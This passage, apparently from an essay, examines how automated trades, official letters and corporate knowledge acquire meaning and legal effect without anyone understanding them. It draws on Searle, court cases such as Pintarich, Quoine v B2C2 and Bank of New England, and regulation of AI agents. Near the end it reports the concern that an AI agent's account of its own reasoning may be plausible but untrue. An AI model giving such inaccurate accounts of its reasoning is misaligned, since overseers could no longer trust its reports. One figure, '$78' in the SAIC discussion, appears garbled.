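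Kroll's argument covers much of what the dealer does with its learned model. Ada chose the training data, somebody decided that the test results were good enough, and the owner let the model sell at night without supervision. The dealer may or may not be able to explain and defend these decisions. The argument fits the high-frequency trading firms that Lange visited even better, because their managers deliberately kept employees from seeing the whole system.

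But Kroll goes too far when he claims that people can always explain a system's mechanism, not just examine it. Barez and colleagues describe researchers who have full access to large models and still cannot explain most of what the models do. A firm that chose to use an opaque model should answer for it, but that choice doesn't mean anyone can now say why the model sold at 02:14.

Hall applies a similar idea to trading. He warns that a simplified description may fit several models that differ in subtle ways, so a manager needs to understand more than the simplification. Anyone who uses a very complex model has chosen it over a simpler one, and Hall holds the manager responsible if the difference between the two causes trouble. He understood that some firms were already taking a less dangerous approach, using deep learning to look for patterns in the market and then trading on those patterns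 with simpler, more predictable programs.

The dealer could do the same. If the learned model showed Ada that the price of copper tends to keep falling after a certain combination of events, she could write her own rule based on that pattern and have the system sell by it. She might not know why the pattern held, as doctors once did not know why aspirin worked, but she could explain every sale by pointing to the rule. But her rule would leave out whatever the model had learned that she could not put into words, which may be why the dealer wanted a learned model.

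## How a transaction can have a meaning nobody has in mind

The dealer has owed the buyer 400 tonnes of copper since 02:14, even if nobody ever finds out why the learned model sold. For the first few hours, nobody knew the debt existed. That should be impossible if a transaction gets its meaning from somebody's thoughts. Philosophers who study social facts, such as debts, borders and marriages, have an explanation that suggests a way out of the four-claim puzzle. Perhaps nobody has to understand a particular sale for it to be a sale.

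### Rules that make something count as a sale

In *Social Ontology*, Searle (2006), who also devised the Chinese room, argues that a piece of paper's physics and chemistry are not enough to make it a twenty-dollar bill. People also have to accept it as money. He compares this to a community that builds a wall around its dwellings. The wall decays to a line of stones, but people still accept that they must not cross it. The stones now do the wall's job only because people give them the status of a boundary.

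Searle thinks such statuses depend on rules of the form "X counts as Y in context C". The rules can build on each other. Making certain noises counts as uttering an English sentence, uttering that sentence counts as making a promise, and making the promise may count as entering into a contract. The dealer's sale could have a similar structure:

| X | Counts as Y | In context C |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output is "sell" | An order to sell 400 tonnes | The dealer has connected the model to its trading system |
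| The order and a matching bid from the buyer's program | A contract of sale | Both firms have agreed to trade this way |
| The contract | A duty to deliver copper and a duty to pay for it | The law enforces such contracts |

The duties in the last row give people reasons to act regardless of what they want. The dealer has to release the copper even if the owner regrets the sale. Duties also last when nobody is thinking about them. Searle points out that if someone promises today to do something next week, the obligation continues while everyone is asleep.

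However, someone was awake to make that promise, whereas the dealer's duty began during the night. To explain the dealer's duty, Searle must add that people can accept a general rule without considering every case it covers. *Three Kinds of Social Kinds* (Khalidi 2015) discusses Searle's example of a ten-dollar bill that falls straight from the printing press into a crack in the floorboards. The bill is money, although nobody has ever thought about it. *Social Entities* (Thomasson) uses the legend of the sword in the stone. If a society accepts that whoever pulls out the sword is king, and a passing foreigner does so unseen, the society has a king without knowing it.

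Rules about a single thing do not allow this. If people make a river their border by accepting that this very river is the border, they cannot all be unaware that it is. Thomasson also adds a type of rule that Searle's formula does not cover, one that creates something new. When founders file the right papers, they create a company, which is not identical to the founders or the papers. The metals dealer exists because of a rule like this, and presumably so does the contract it made at 02:14.

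So the sale could have its meaning because people in the metals trade had long accepted rules under which an exchange of orders like this one is a sale. Nobody had to apply the rules that night. This is a good account of what the sale was, but it does not help the auditor who wants to know why it happened. It also still requires minds, since there would be no sales if nobody had ever accepted the rules.

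### How a sale differs from a fault in the records

A database fault could move 400 tonnes from the dealer's account to the buyer's and leave the same entries as the sale. The nature of records helps explain the difference. In an exchange with Searle, the philosopher Barry Smith objected that the money in a bank account is not a physical object with a special status, because the bank holds only computer records. Searle came to agree that money does not require coins or notes, but he denies that the records are the money. People who play blindfold chess use symbols for the pieces, but the symbols do not become chess pieces. Similarly, the bank's entries represent how much its customers have the right to spend.

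If entries only represent who owns what, they can be wrong. The database fault would leave the same records as the sale, but they would be mistaken because the copper would still belong to the dealer. After the sale, they would be correct because the two programs had exchanged orders that counted as a contract.

A fault can create a transaction if it produces something that the accepted rules treat as an order. Knight Capital's unwanted trades began with a fault, but they were real trades because its router sent real orders to the exchanges.

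### Facts that exist before anyone has the concept

People must at least have the idea of a sale before anything can count as one. Thomasson argues that some social facts can exist without anyone having the idea of them. A society can be in a recession, for example, even if nobody in it has the concept of a recession. People accept rules about hiring, wages and sales, and the recession is a by-product of many transactions made under those rules. Similarly, a firm's decisions about pay and promotion can add up to a system biased against women, even if nobody intended or noticed it.

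According to Khalidi, Searle later conceded that there are such facts and called them "systematic fallouts" of the facts people create by accepting rules. Khalidi himself distinguishes three cases:

| Examples | Must people have the concept? | Must someone regard this particular instance as one? |
|---|---|---|
| Recession, racism | No | No |
| Money, war | Yes | No |
| Prime minister, permanent resident | Yes | Yes |

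Khalidi disagrees with Searle about war. Searle imagines a Paris cocktail party that gets out of hand and causes more casualties than the Battle of Austerlitz, and holds that it is still not a war because nobody thinks it is one. Khalidi replies that a border skirmish could grow into a war without anyone regarding it as one at the time, since historians also consider factors such as the number of troops and the length of the fighting.

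The 02:14 sale seems to be like money, in that the metals trade needs the concept of a sale, but nobody has to think of this particular sale. Its effects may be more like a recession. If dozens of dealers use similar models, and a small fall in price leads them all to sell on the same night, they may cause a kind of crash that nobody has yet named or described. The staff of every firm could fully understand their own sales without knowing anything about the crash.

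### A letter that no official had in mind

A lot of money can depend on whether an act belongs with banknotes or with prime ministers. In late 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office A$1,156,787.72, of which about A$335,000 was interest. His accountant asked the office to cancel the interest. Ian Celantano, the official handling the request, discussed the debt with Pintarich, who wanted the terms in writing so he could show his bank.

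Celantano typed some details into a template, and a computer system produced the letter and sent it from another location. He did not read it before it was sent. In the letter, the office agreed to accept A$839,115.43, including interest, by 30 January 2015. The bank lent Pintarich the money after seeing the letter, and he paid on time.

If this payment settled everything, the office had given up about A$318,000. But Celantano had meant only to let Pintarich pay the tax first while the office considered the interest. He could not explain how the sentence about interest had got into the letter. He also believed, wrongly, that he had no authority to cancel so much. The office later cancelled part of the interest and demanded the rest. Pintarich argued that it had already decided the matter in December 2014 and could not decide it again.

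In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three judges of the Federal Court of Australia agreed that a letter from the tax office, on its natural reading, meant that a payment would settle the whole debt. They therefore accepted that an official letter can have a meaning that no official had in mind. They disagreed about whether the office had made a decision.

Justices Moshinsky and Derrington, the majority, held that a decision to cancel interest requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and some outward expression of it. The letter was an outward expression, but neither Celantano nor anyone else had reached a conclusion about the interest, so there was no decision. They accepted that this might seem unfair and might make people less sure whether they could rely on official letters, but they thought such a situation was unlikely to arise often.

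Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the majority's test described how officials usually make decisions, but that this description was quickly becoming out of date. Government departments already used automated systems to make decisions in bulk, and in share trading "machines make contracts with machines." He preferred to ask whether the act fell within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand it as a decision. A tax demand from a dog catcher would fail this test, but Pintarich's letter passed. Celantano had the authority to cancel the interest and was doing his job when he sent the letter. Kerr compared him to an official who dictates a letter, gets back a version with a mistake, and signs it without checking. He added that a court order is still a decision even if it fails to express what the judge intended.

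In Khalidi's terms, the majority treated a decision rather like the appointment of a prime minister, which requires somebody to have the particular case in mind. Kerr treated it more like a banknote, which can be money without anybody having that particular note in mind. Searle's account explains what the judges disagreed about but does not settle who was right, because under it the rules are whatever people accept, and the judges disagreed about what people accept.

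Kerr has the better argument about reliance. Neither Pintarich nor his bank could have known what Celantano was thinking, and such mistakes will become more common as officials leave more of their letters to software. The majority's approach has the advantage of preventing a badly chosen template from giving away public money that nobody decided to give up. Australia's High Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018. A tax practitioner writing for The Tax Institute (2018) found the legal point intellectually interesting but of no practical help in running a modern tax system.

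If sales had to meet the majority's test, the dealer's sales under Ada's rule might pass, because she had concluded in advance that the dealer should sell whenever the loss exceeded the limit. With the learned model, nobody reached that conclusion. The case, however, was about an official's power under a tax statute. At the hearing, Pintarich also sought to argue that the letter had created a contract, but the Federal Court of Australia ruled that he had raised the point too late. The judgment therefore leaves open whether a contract requires anyone to have reached a conclusion, and contract law has its own approach to automated sales.

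### Prices that people can no longer read

A price can also be informative without anyone intending it to be. The economist Friedrich Hayek made this point in his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. If tin becomes scarcer, because a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for the metal, its price rises and people all over the world start using less of it. Very few of them know the cause, and Hayek stresses that they only need to know that tin now costs more.

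Brunnermeier argues that learned models could make prices much less informative. To work out from a price what other traders know, people need some idea of how that knowledge affected the price. Suppose everyone knows that copper falls by $50 a tonne for every 1 per cent drop in expected demand. If copper falls by $200, they can infer that traders expect demand to drop by

200 ÷ 50 = 4 per cent.

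Now suppose that learned models also push the price down, by an amount *m* that nobody can predict or explain. If *d* is the expected drop in demand in per cent, then

200 = 50*d* + *m*.

This equation has many solutions. Traders might expect a drop of 4 per cent, with no effect from the models; a drop of 1 per cent, with the models responsible for the other $150; or no drop at all. The information may still affect the price, but nobody can recover it.

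Hayek's buyers of tin would not notice this problem immediately, because they never tried to work out why the price had changed. A factory that can buy copper for $200 less saves money whatever the reason. But if the models were selling because of a pattern unrelated to copper, the lower price would mislead the factory into using more copper when copper had not become more plentiful. Hayek's argument requires prices to reflect real scarcity, even if the people who respond to them don't know its cause.

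Brunnermeier also expects unexplained prices to become less stable. When a price falls too far, traders who understand why can profit by buying, which limits the fall. Traders who cannot explain the fall are more reluctant to buy because the price may fall further. He therefore suggests keeping some markets for slow, simple orders, so that people can still trade there if automated trading breaks down.

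Brunnermeier presents this as a bad scenario to prepare for, not as a forecast. People have never been able to read prices perfectly either, since human traders act on rumours and hunches and often keep their reasons secret. His case depends on learned models being harder to interpret than secretive human traders, who at least think in categories other people share. This is plausible for many models, but he does not show how large the effect on prices would be.

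### Communication without a shared thought

The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann gave private thoughts an even smaller role than Searle did. He argued that thoughts never leave people's heads, so communication cannot consist of passing them on. It consists instead of some information, an act of uttering it, and an understanding of both. In his sense, a receiver understands an utterance by taking it as conveying something, so that further communication can build on it, and need not grasp the reasons behind it. Luhmann saw the economy as a chain of payments, each of which makes further payments possible.

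Elena Esposito, a sociologist who studied with Luhmann, applies this idea to software in her 2022 book *Artificial Communication*. She argues that algorithms can take part in communication without being intelligent or thinking anything. For example, a search engine ranks pages partly by the links that people have placed on their websites. None of these people decided the ranking, and the program has no opinion about it, but the user still learns something from it.

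This fits Pintarich's letter well. He and his bank understood it and acted on it, although nobody had intended to tell them what they read. But checking only whether communication continues is too weak a test, because the buyer's program might respond to a garbled message from the dealer exactly as it would to a genuine order. To tell the two apart, the firms would still need rules about what counts as an order, such as those in Searle's account, because Luhmann's definition of communication doesn't supply them.

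Esposito's search engine also has a human user, and Pintarich's letter had human readers. The sale at 02:14 involved only two programs, though people at both firms read about it a few hours later.

### Two companies that trade only with each other

In *Ascended Economy?* (Slate Star Codex, 2016), the blogger Scott Alexander imagines an economy in which people might never read about the trades. One automated company makes mining robots from steel, and another uses mining robots to produce steel. Each sells its product for money or for the other's product, so the two could keep trading even if nobody else wanted steel or robots.

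Such a loop could even grow. Suppose a robot produces 11 tonnes of steel before it wears out, and it takes 10 tonnes to make a new one. A hundred robots then produce 1,100 tonnes, which is enough for 110 new robots. After 50 rounds there would be

100 × 1.1^50 ≈ 11,700 robots.

Anyone who looked only at the companies' output would see a thriving industry.

Alexander gives a reason to expect such loops to be rare. The first companies had to sell to people, the next could sell to those companies, and so on, so every company should ultimately serve some human demand. Hardly anyone would pay to set up a loop that served none, so loops should form only by accident. His example is the two Amazon booksellers whose programs kept raising each other's prices. He also worries that in a supply chain of a hundred companies, each with slightly different aims from the next, the last may do something of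 little use to anyone.

Whether the loop's trades would still mean anything depends on which people and institutions remain around them. While people own the two companies and courts enforce their contracts, the trades are real sales on Searle's account, however useless they are. They create debts, and the owners could sue over a missed delivery. The trades would have a meaning but serve no purpose, whereas the dealer's copper will probably be used in somebody's wiring.

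Suppose that everybody dies and the machines keep running. Thomasson holds that pieces of paper count as money only as long as people accept the rule that makes them money. If the same is true of sales, the machines would still move steel and robots between the two companies, but neither company would owe the other anything. Someone who thinks that AI systems can have beliefs might reply that the companies' programs could accept the rules themselves. Searle would presumably disagree, since he denies that running a program is enough for understanding anything.

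Luhmann held that communication depends on conscious minds in its surroundings, even though their thoughts are not part of it, so on his view one payment leading to the next may not be enough to give the loop more meaning. Each company could still use the price of steel, measured in robots, to decide how much to produce, as Hayek described, but that price would no longer reflect what any person needed. If the robot company then failed to deliver, the steel company's program might record a debt, but it would not matter to anyone whether the record was correct.

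## What courts say a company knew

A judge or jury trying a company for fraud has to decide what the company knew, because fraud, like many other offences, requires a guilty state of mind. Lawyers have therefore found ways to answer that question without settling whether companies have minds.

### Whose knowledge counts

Courts mainly rely on attribution, the legal step of treating a person's act or state of mind as the company's own. *Functional Corporate Knowledge* (Diamantis, 2019) explains that under long-established American law, what employees do and know counts as what their company does and knows. If Ben learned through his work that some of the dealer's copper was stolen, the dealer would know it too, even if Ben told nobody. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (Perrier, 2025) describes a narrower approach, the identification doctrine, under which courts consider only the people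 who are the company's "directing mind and will". At the metals dealer, this would probably mean the owner.

Under both approaches, a single person must have known all the relevant facts, so a firm can protect itself by making sure nobody does. *Functional Corporate Knowledge* points out that the more each employee knows, the easier it is to prosecute the firm. The high-frequency trading firms that Lange visited divided up their code to prevent theft, but a firm with something to hide could do the same to avoid a conviction. Some American courts have responded by adding together what the employees knew.

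### Thirty-one cash withdrawals

The best-known example is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), decided by the First Circuit, a US federal appeal court. On 31 occasions between May 1983 and July 1984, a regular customer, James McDonough, handed a teller at one of the bank's branches between two and four cheques, each for less than $10,000. Each time he left with a single bundle of cash worth more than $10,000. Banks had to report any cash transaction above that amount within 15 days. The Bank of New England reported none of these until May 1985, shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena.

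The jury convicted the bank on all 31 counts. It acquitted all the other defendants, namely McDonough and two former head tellers accused of helping the bank break the law.

The trial judge had told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what all its employees knew through their work. If one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, a second knew another part and a third knew the rest, the bank knew the whole requirement. The bank objected that a jury could then convict it merely for poor internal communication. The First Circuit replied that the instruction was "not only proper but necessary", because large companies divide their work and knowledge into small parts. The court relied on a line of cases about trucking companies, according to *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm*, and a few courts have since declined to follow its ruling.

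This comes close to making pooled knowledge, meaning whatever follows from everything the members know, a legal rule. The rule is reasonable when the parts are easy to combine. Suppose one teller knows that the bank must report withdrawals above $10,000, and another knows that several cheques cashed together count as one withdrawal. Anyone who heard both facts would see at once that the bank had to report McDonough's visits. When the inference is harder, the rule could attribute to a bank a conclusion that its staff would not have reached even if they had all met to discuss it.

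The judges quoted an earlier court's view that a company cannot excuse itself by saying that no single employee had all the information, so none "comprehended its full import". They did not claim that anybody had drawn the conclusion. Courts may treat the company as if somebody had understood, because otherwise it would benefit from nobody having done so.

To convict the bank, the jury had to find wilfulness as well as knowledge. It could find wilfulness if an employee had deliberately failed to file a report or if the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to its duties. The evidence of wilfulness was strong. A former teller testified that one of the head tellers knew the withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to report one because McDonough was "a good customer". Other staff guessed that he was a bookmaker. So although this is the leading case on scattered knowledge,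 the jury may never have needed to add up what different employees knew.

Under the First Circuit's rule, which pools employees' knowledge, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia would probably have been held to know from the start that it was failing to report large cash deposits. But a prosecutor would still have had to show that the bank acted wilfully, and the Australian judge found no deliberate intention to break the law.

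### Scraps of innocent knowledge

The D.C. Circuit, another federal appeal court, rejected combining employees' knowledge to decide what a company knew in *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010). The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission hired the company, known as SAIC, in 1992 to advise it on possible rules for recycling radioactive material. SAIC promised to avoid conflicts of interest and to disclose any that arose. But it also worked for two companies on a clean-up project in Tennessee that involved recycling such material, and one of its vice-presidents was on the board of a trade association for radioactive metal recyclers.

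The government sued SAIC under the False Claims Act, which penalises anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for public money. The trial judge told the jury to treat what all of SAIC's employees knew as "one collective pool of information". If that pool gave a reasonably complete picture of the false claims, the jury could find that SAIC had acted knowingly. The jury found against SAIC and put the government's loss at about $1.97 million. The Act triples such losses and adds civil penalties, so SAIC owed about $6.5 million.

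The D.C. Circuit upheld the $78 but ordered a new trial on the rest. Under the Act, people act knowingly if they know that a claim is false, deliberately avoid finding out or recklessly disregard the truth. Honest mistakes and ordinary negligence do not count. But the trial judge's instruction allowed the jury to find SAIC liable even if nobody there knew about both the government contract and the other work, and even if the company had taken reasonable steps to look for conflicts. The appeals court, quoting another court, objected to piecing together guilt from "scraps of innocent knowledge".

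The judges did not clear SAIC. Some employees apparently knew about both the contract and the conflicting work, and a jury could have relied on their knowledge alone. The judges added that if a contractor's own structure kept it from learning that its claims were false, this might show that it was reckless or deliberately ignorant, so they thought the False Claims Act already dealt with the problem that had worried the First Circuit. They also distinguished the First Circuit's case because it required guilty intent in particular employees. This is a generous reading, since the jury in that case could also have convicted the bank for its indifference as an organisation.

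Suppose again that Chen, at the metals dealer, is awake at 02:14 and watching the price, while Ada knows only her rule and Ben knows only the stock. The table shows whether, under each of the two approaches, the dealer would know at that moment that its program had sold the copper.

| Way of deciding | Program uses Ada's rule | Program uses the learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Find one employee who knew | No | No |
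| Find out whether the owner knew | No | No |
| Add up what all the employees knew, as in *Bank of New England* | Yes | No |
| Find one employee who knew, or show that the dealer was reckless or deliberately ignorant, as in *Science Applications* | Only if the dealer was reckless or deliberately ignorant | Only if the dealer was reckless or deliberately ignorant |

The learned model changes the answer only when a court adds up the employees' knowledge, because even their combined knowledge does not include the sale. The dealer would then know less in law because it had bought software it understood less well. Under the D.C. Circuit's approach, a court can avoid this odd result by asking why the dealer did not know and whether it was reckless to install such a model.

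The First Circuit was right that facts scattered among a company's employees can still be available to the company, and that it may have a duty to bring them together. But the D.C. Circuit was right that a company can have all the facts without anyone connecting them. Fraud requires somebody who sees what the facts amount to, or who is to blame for not seeing it. This requirement is closer to the idea of grasping, although neither court required anyone to understand why the company's systems worked as they did.

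NYU's *Getting Comfortable with Collective Knowledge* proposes a compromise. Courts could combine what employees knew, but would consider whether the company was in a position to know the fact and how common suitable information systems were among similar companies. The Commonwealth Bank held both sets of reports that the regulator later compared, so it was clearly in a position to know. Its guilt might then depend on whether other banks routinely made the same comparison.

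### A sale at 250 times the market price

Fraud cases concern what a company knew while its employees were at work. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide what a company knew about sales its software made without anyone's knowledge.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. It also placed most of the standing offers to buy and sell that kept trading going, using a program that copied prices from other exchanges. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update this program, which then stopped placing new orders to trade Ethereum for Bitcoin. The old orders ran out over the next six days.

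By 19 April there were so few orders left that the exchange's software wrongly classed two customers who had borrowed Ethereum as borrowers who might be unable to repay. It automatically bought Ethereum for them at the best price on offer. That price came from B2C2, a trading firm whose own software normally calculated its prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. Maxime Boonen, a director of B2C2 who had designed the software almost alone, had set a fallback price for times when there were too few orders. The fallback was 10 bitcoins for one unit of Ethereum, while the market price was about 0.04 bitcoins.

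B2C2's program made 13 sales at or just below the fallback price, about 250 times the market price. It sold roughly 309 units of Ethereum, which were worth about

309 × 0.04 ≈ 12.4 bitcoins,

and received about 3,093 bitcoins for them. The two customers did not have that many, so their accounts went below zero. Quoine noticed the sales the next day, cancelled them and reversed the payments. Its own terms of use described a completed order as irreversible, and B2C2 sued.

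Quoine's main defence was that the two customers had bought by mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one side is mistaken about a basic term and the other side actually knows this. If the other side didn't know but should have, a court can still set the contract aside, provided that side also behaved unconscionably. Nobody at B2C2 had known that the sales were happening, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge to examine, and at what time.

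### What the programmer knew

All the judges in the majority accepted that software can make a binding contract without the people on either side being aware of it. They compared this to a ticket machine, whose owner makes an offer by leaving it ready to take money. For Singapore, at least, this answers a question that the *Pintarich* case left open in Australia. A sale can bind the seller even if nobody has reached a conclusion about that particular sale.

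To decide what B2C2 knew, the majority of the Singapore Court of Appeal examined the programmer's state of mind. Both firms' programs were deterministic, so they always gave the same output for the same input. The majority reasoned that such a program does only what its programmer wrote it to do. It therefore asked whether Boonen, when he set the fallback price, knew or ought to have known that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept it, and whether he meant to take advantage of such a mistake.

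The majority found that Boonen had not known about the mistake in advance. He had chosen the fallback price mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He had lowered it twice, from a very high number to 50 bitcoins and then to 10. He thought a sale at that price was unlikely and had not considered what might happen to customers with loans. To know about the mistake, he would have had to foresee "a perfect storm" that began with Quoine's passwords. The majority also thought that the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would work rather than about a term of the contract. It held that Quoine had broken its contract with B2C2 by cancelling the sales.

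Lord Mance dissented. He recognised that a rule about knowledge is hard to apply when neither side could have been aware of the mistake as it happened, so he asked what B2C2 would actually have thought if it had known the circumstances at the time. He also held that a court may consider a party's conduct in trying to keep the benefit of a mistake it has since discovered.

On this approach, Boonen's email the next morning looks important. Its subject line was "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently", which suggests that he would have recognised the problem immediately if he had been watching. The majority gave the email little weight because it showed only what he thought afterwards. Quoine similarly argued that the court should imagine the traders meeting face to face just before the sales, but the majority rejected this as "wholly artificial". Both sides had chosen to trade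 by software and had not kept a right to check the terms before they were bound.

The majority's approach gives other traders the certainty they need that a completed sale will stand, as Quoine had promised. But Lord Mance came closer to addressing whether anyone would have understood the sales, since a person who sees a price 250 times too high can tell that something has gone wrong without understanding either program. His approach would be less useful for the dealer's sale at 02:14. The dealer sold to the highest bidder in a falling market, and if a learned model made the sale, even an expert watching might be unable to tell whether it was a mistake.

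### When nobody wrote the rule

The majority's approach is easy to apply to Ada's rule. If a buyer or seller complained of a mistake, a court could ask Ada what she had in mind when she wrote the rule. The learned model's rule came out of training, so there is no author to ask.

The court's approach of examining the programmer's mind may not apply to the dealer's model. Once trained, the model may well give the same output every time for the same input, which would make it deterministic by the court's definition. But the majority also stressed that B2C2's program could only do what Boonen had programmed it to do. Nobody programmed the learned model's responses, so this reason for examining the programmer's mind does not apply.

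A court might still consider what Ada knew, since she chose the past trades used to train the model and checked the results. It would ask whether she knew or ought to have known that the model would make offers only a mistaken person would accept. Usually the answer would be no, because she cannot predict what the model will offer in an unusual market. The dealer could then keep the profit from almost any freak sale, and would be better protected the less Ada knew about her model.

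Two features of the majority's approach limit this problem. When a court asks what Ada ought to have known, it can consider tests that a reasonable person in her position would have run. The majority also counted anything the people running a program learn before the contract is made. If Chen noticed on Monday that the model set absurd asking prices whenever a data feed failed, and left it running in the hope of a windfall, the dealer could not rely on Ada's ignorance on Tuesday.

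The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) took another approach in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, which countries can adopt as part of their own law. According to a summary by the legal scholar Xiaoshui Zhai, cited in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), whoever uses an automated system is responsible for its transactions unless the other party knew or ought to have realised that the system was acting in an unintended way.

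Under this rule a court does not have to identify an author. The dealer would be bound by the 02:14 sale whether the program used Ada's rule or the learned model, because the buyer had no reason to suspect a fault. But the other party may also be trading through a program while its people are asleep. If the dealer's model had offered copper at one 250th of the market price and the buyer's program had accepted, a court would still have to decide who at the buyer should have realised something was wrong, and when. It could ask what the buyer's programmer should have foreseen, as the Singapore majority would, or what its traders would have thought if they had been watching, as Lord Mance would. The problem remains under the model law, but it moves from the firm whose software went wrong to the firm that benefited, which seems fairer.

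### Reading a company's mind from its systems

The legal scholar Elise Bant has proposed that courts work out a company's state of mind from its systems instead of searching for a person who had it. Perrier connects her work with the theory of the extended mind, which holds that a notebook can be part of someone's memory. Scholars who apply this theory to companies treat servers, databases and algorithms as part of how a company thinks. On this view, a company's knowledge includes what these systems contain, even if no employee has read it.

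This is an attractive way to find out what a company is trying to do. Ada's rule is better evidence of the dealer's policy on losses than anything the owner might say in court. The approach is less convincing as a way to find out what a company knew, because it implies that Knight Capital knew about the old code on its eighth server, although no employee did. A court would describe Knight's fault more accurately if it fined the company for poor controls than if it said the company knew about the code. If the system is a learned model, it may contain the reason for a sale, but in a form that neither the company nor the court can read.

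Perrier tries to make the idea more precise with a formula. It measures how well a company can establish a given fact, on a scale from 0 to 1, by how quickly and how reliably it could find out. For any procedure the company could use, such as searching its emails,

score = (1 − *e*) ÷ (1 + *t*/*r*),

where *t* is the time the procedure takes, *r* is a reference time chosen to suit the context and *e* is the chance of error. If the procedure consists of a search, an AI-written answer and a check, with independent chances of error *a*, *b* and *c*, then

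*e* = 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)(1 − *c*).

The company gets the score of its best available procedure. If that score reaches a threshold that depends on the legal context, the company counts as knowing the fact.

Perrier tested the formula on two imaginary companies with the same 62 documents. One used an old keyword search, and the other used a modern search by meaning together with a language model. In one task, both found the right answer without error. The modern system took 2.06 seconds and the old one 5.90 seconds. The published scores fit a reference time of 10 seconds:

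- modern system: 1 ÷ (1 + 2.06/10) ≈ 0.83
- old system: 1 ÷ (1 + 5.90/10) ≈ 0.63

With the threshold at 0.7, the company with the modern system knew the fact and the other did not.

This result is strange because the second company could have had the correct answer in under six seconds. With a reference time of one minute, it would score about 0.91 and would also count as knowing the fact. The formula therefore gives a definite answer only after someone has chosen the reference time and the threshold, and lawyers would disagree about those choices. The times were also simulated, so the test illustrates the formula but provides no evidence about real companies.

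The other tasks are better evidence for it. Some of the incriminating documents used euphemisms, such as "market harmony" for price fixing, and in two of the four tasks the keyword search missed necessary documents that the modern system found. Small errors also add up quickly in the formula. If the search, the answer and the check each go wrong 5 per cent of the time, the total error is about 14 per cent, and the modern system's score falls from 0.83 to 0.71, barely above the threshold.

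Perrier uses the score to separate several legal ideas. A company actually knows a fact if it has run a good enough procedure to establish that fact. It ought to have known if such a procedure was available and it did not use it. It is wilfully blind if it deliberately avoids a quick and reliable check, for example when a manager tells the compliance team not to run a search that would take seconds. This fits the D.C. Circuit's concern about companies that arrange not to find out.

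The formula gives the metals dealer separate scores for knowing that the program sold copper and knowing why. The score for the sale would be high, because anyone who opened the trading log could find it in seconds. If the dealer had an AI agent that explained the learned model's sales in two seconds but was right only half the time, the score for the explanation would be about 0.42. The formula measures access to correct answers but has no term for whether anyone can use them. If the agent became almost always right, the dealer would therefore count as knowing why its copper was sold, even if Ada, Ben and Chen could not understand any of the explanation.

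### Risks that a firm cannot know about

Courts examine a company's knowledge after something has gone wrong, but regulators rely on it beforehand. Reed and colleagues argued in July 2026 that regulation depends on assuming that the people who work at a firm know what risks their activities create and can control them, and that the firm can explain why a control failed.

AI agents weaken all of these assumptions because they choose their own steps and can make payments on their own. A regulator could treat an agent like an employee, since firms already answer for what their staff do. Reed and colleagues object that agents are harder to predict than employees, and that an agent's account of its own reasoning may be plausible but untrue. They add that legal responsibility for agents and machines is not absolute, and usually depends on which risks a firm could have foreseen and what precautions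 it took.

Other companies hold much of the missing knowledge. The developer that trained a model knows some of the ways it fails, but does not know how customers will use it. Another company may adapt the model for a particular industry. The firm that uses it knows its own business best, but its suppliers may keep what they know confidential. Some risks arise only when the suppliers' products are combined, so nobody knows about them until the system is running.

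Even the First Circuit's generous rule would not help here, because it adds up knowledge only within one company. Suppose the developer of the dealer's model knows that the model sells too readily when a price feed freezes, and Chen knows that the dealer's feed often freezes. Together they could predict a bad sale. But the developer's staff do not work for the dealer, so a court that added up what the dealer's employees knew would count only what Chen knew. The Singapore majority's approach would have the same problem. Boonen was both a director of B2C2 and its programmer, so it was natural to treat his knowledge as the company's, but a dealer that rents its software may never have met the person who wrote it.

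Reed and colleagues conclude that regulators should also place duties on developers and other suppliers, in proportion to what each knows and can control. The firm that uses the system would remain primarily responsible. Microsoft funded the research, although this conclusion would mean more regulation for AI suppliers such as Microsoft.

Their argument is strongest for rules that require a firm to predict what its software will do. Many useful precautions do not require prediction, including the second check of the installation that Knight lacked. A regulator could require the metals dealer to cap the size of its night-time sales and to stop the model when a price feed freezes, even if nobody at the dealer, the developer or the regulator could predict what the model would do next.
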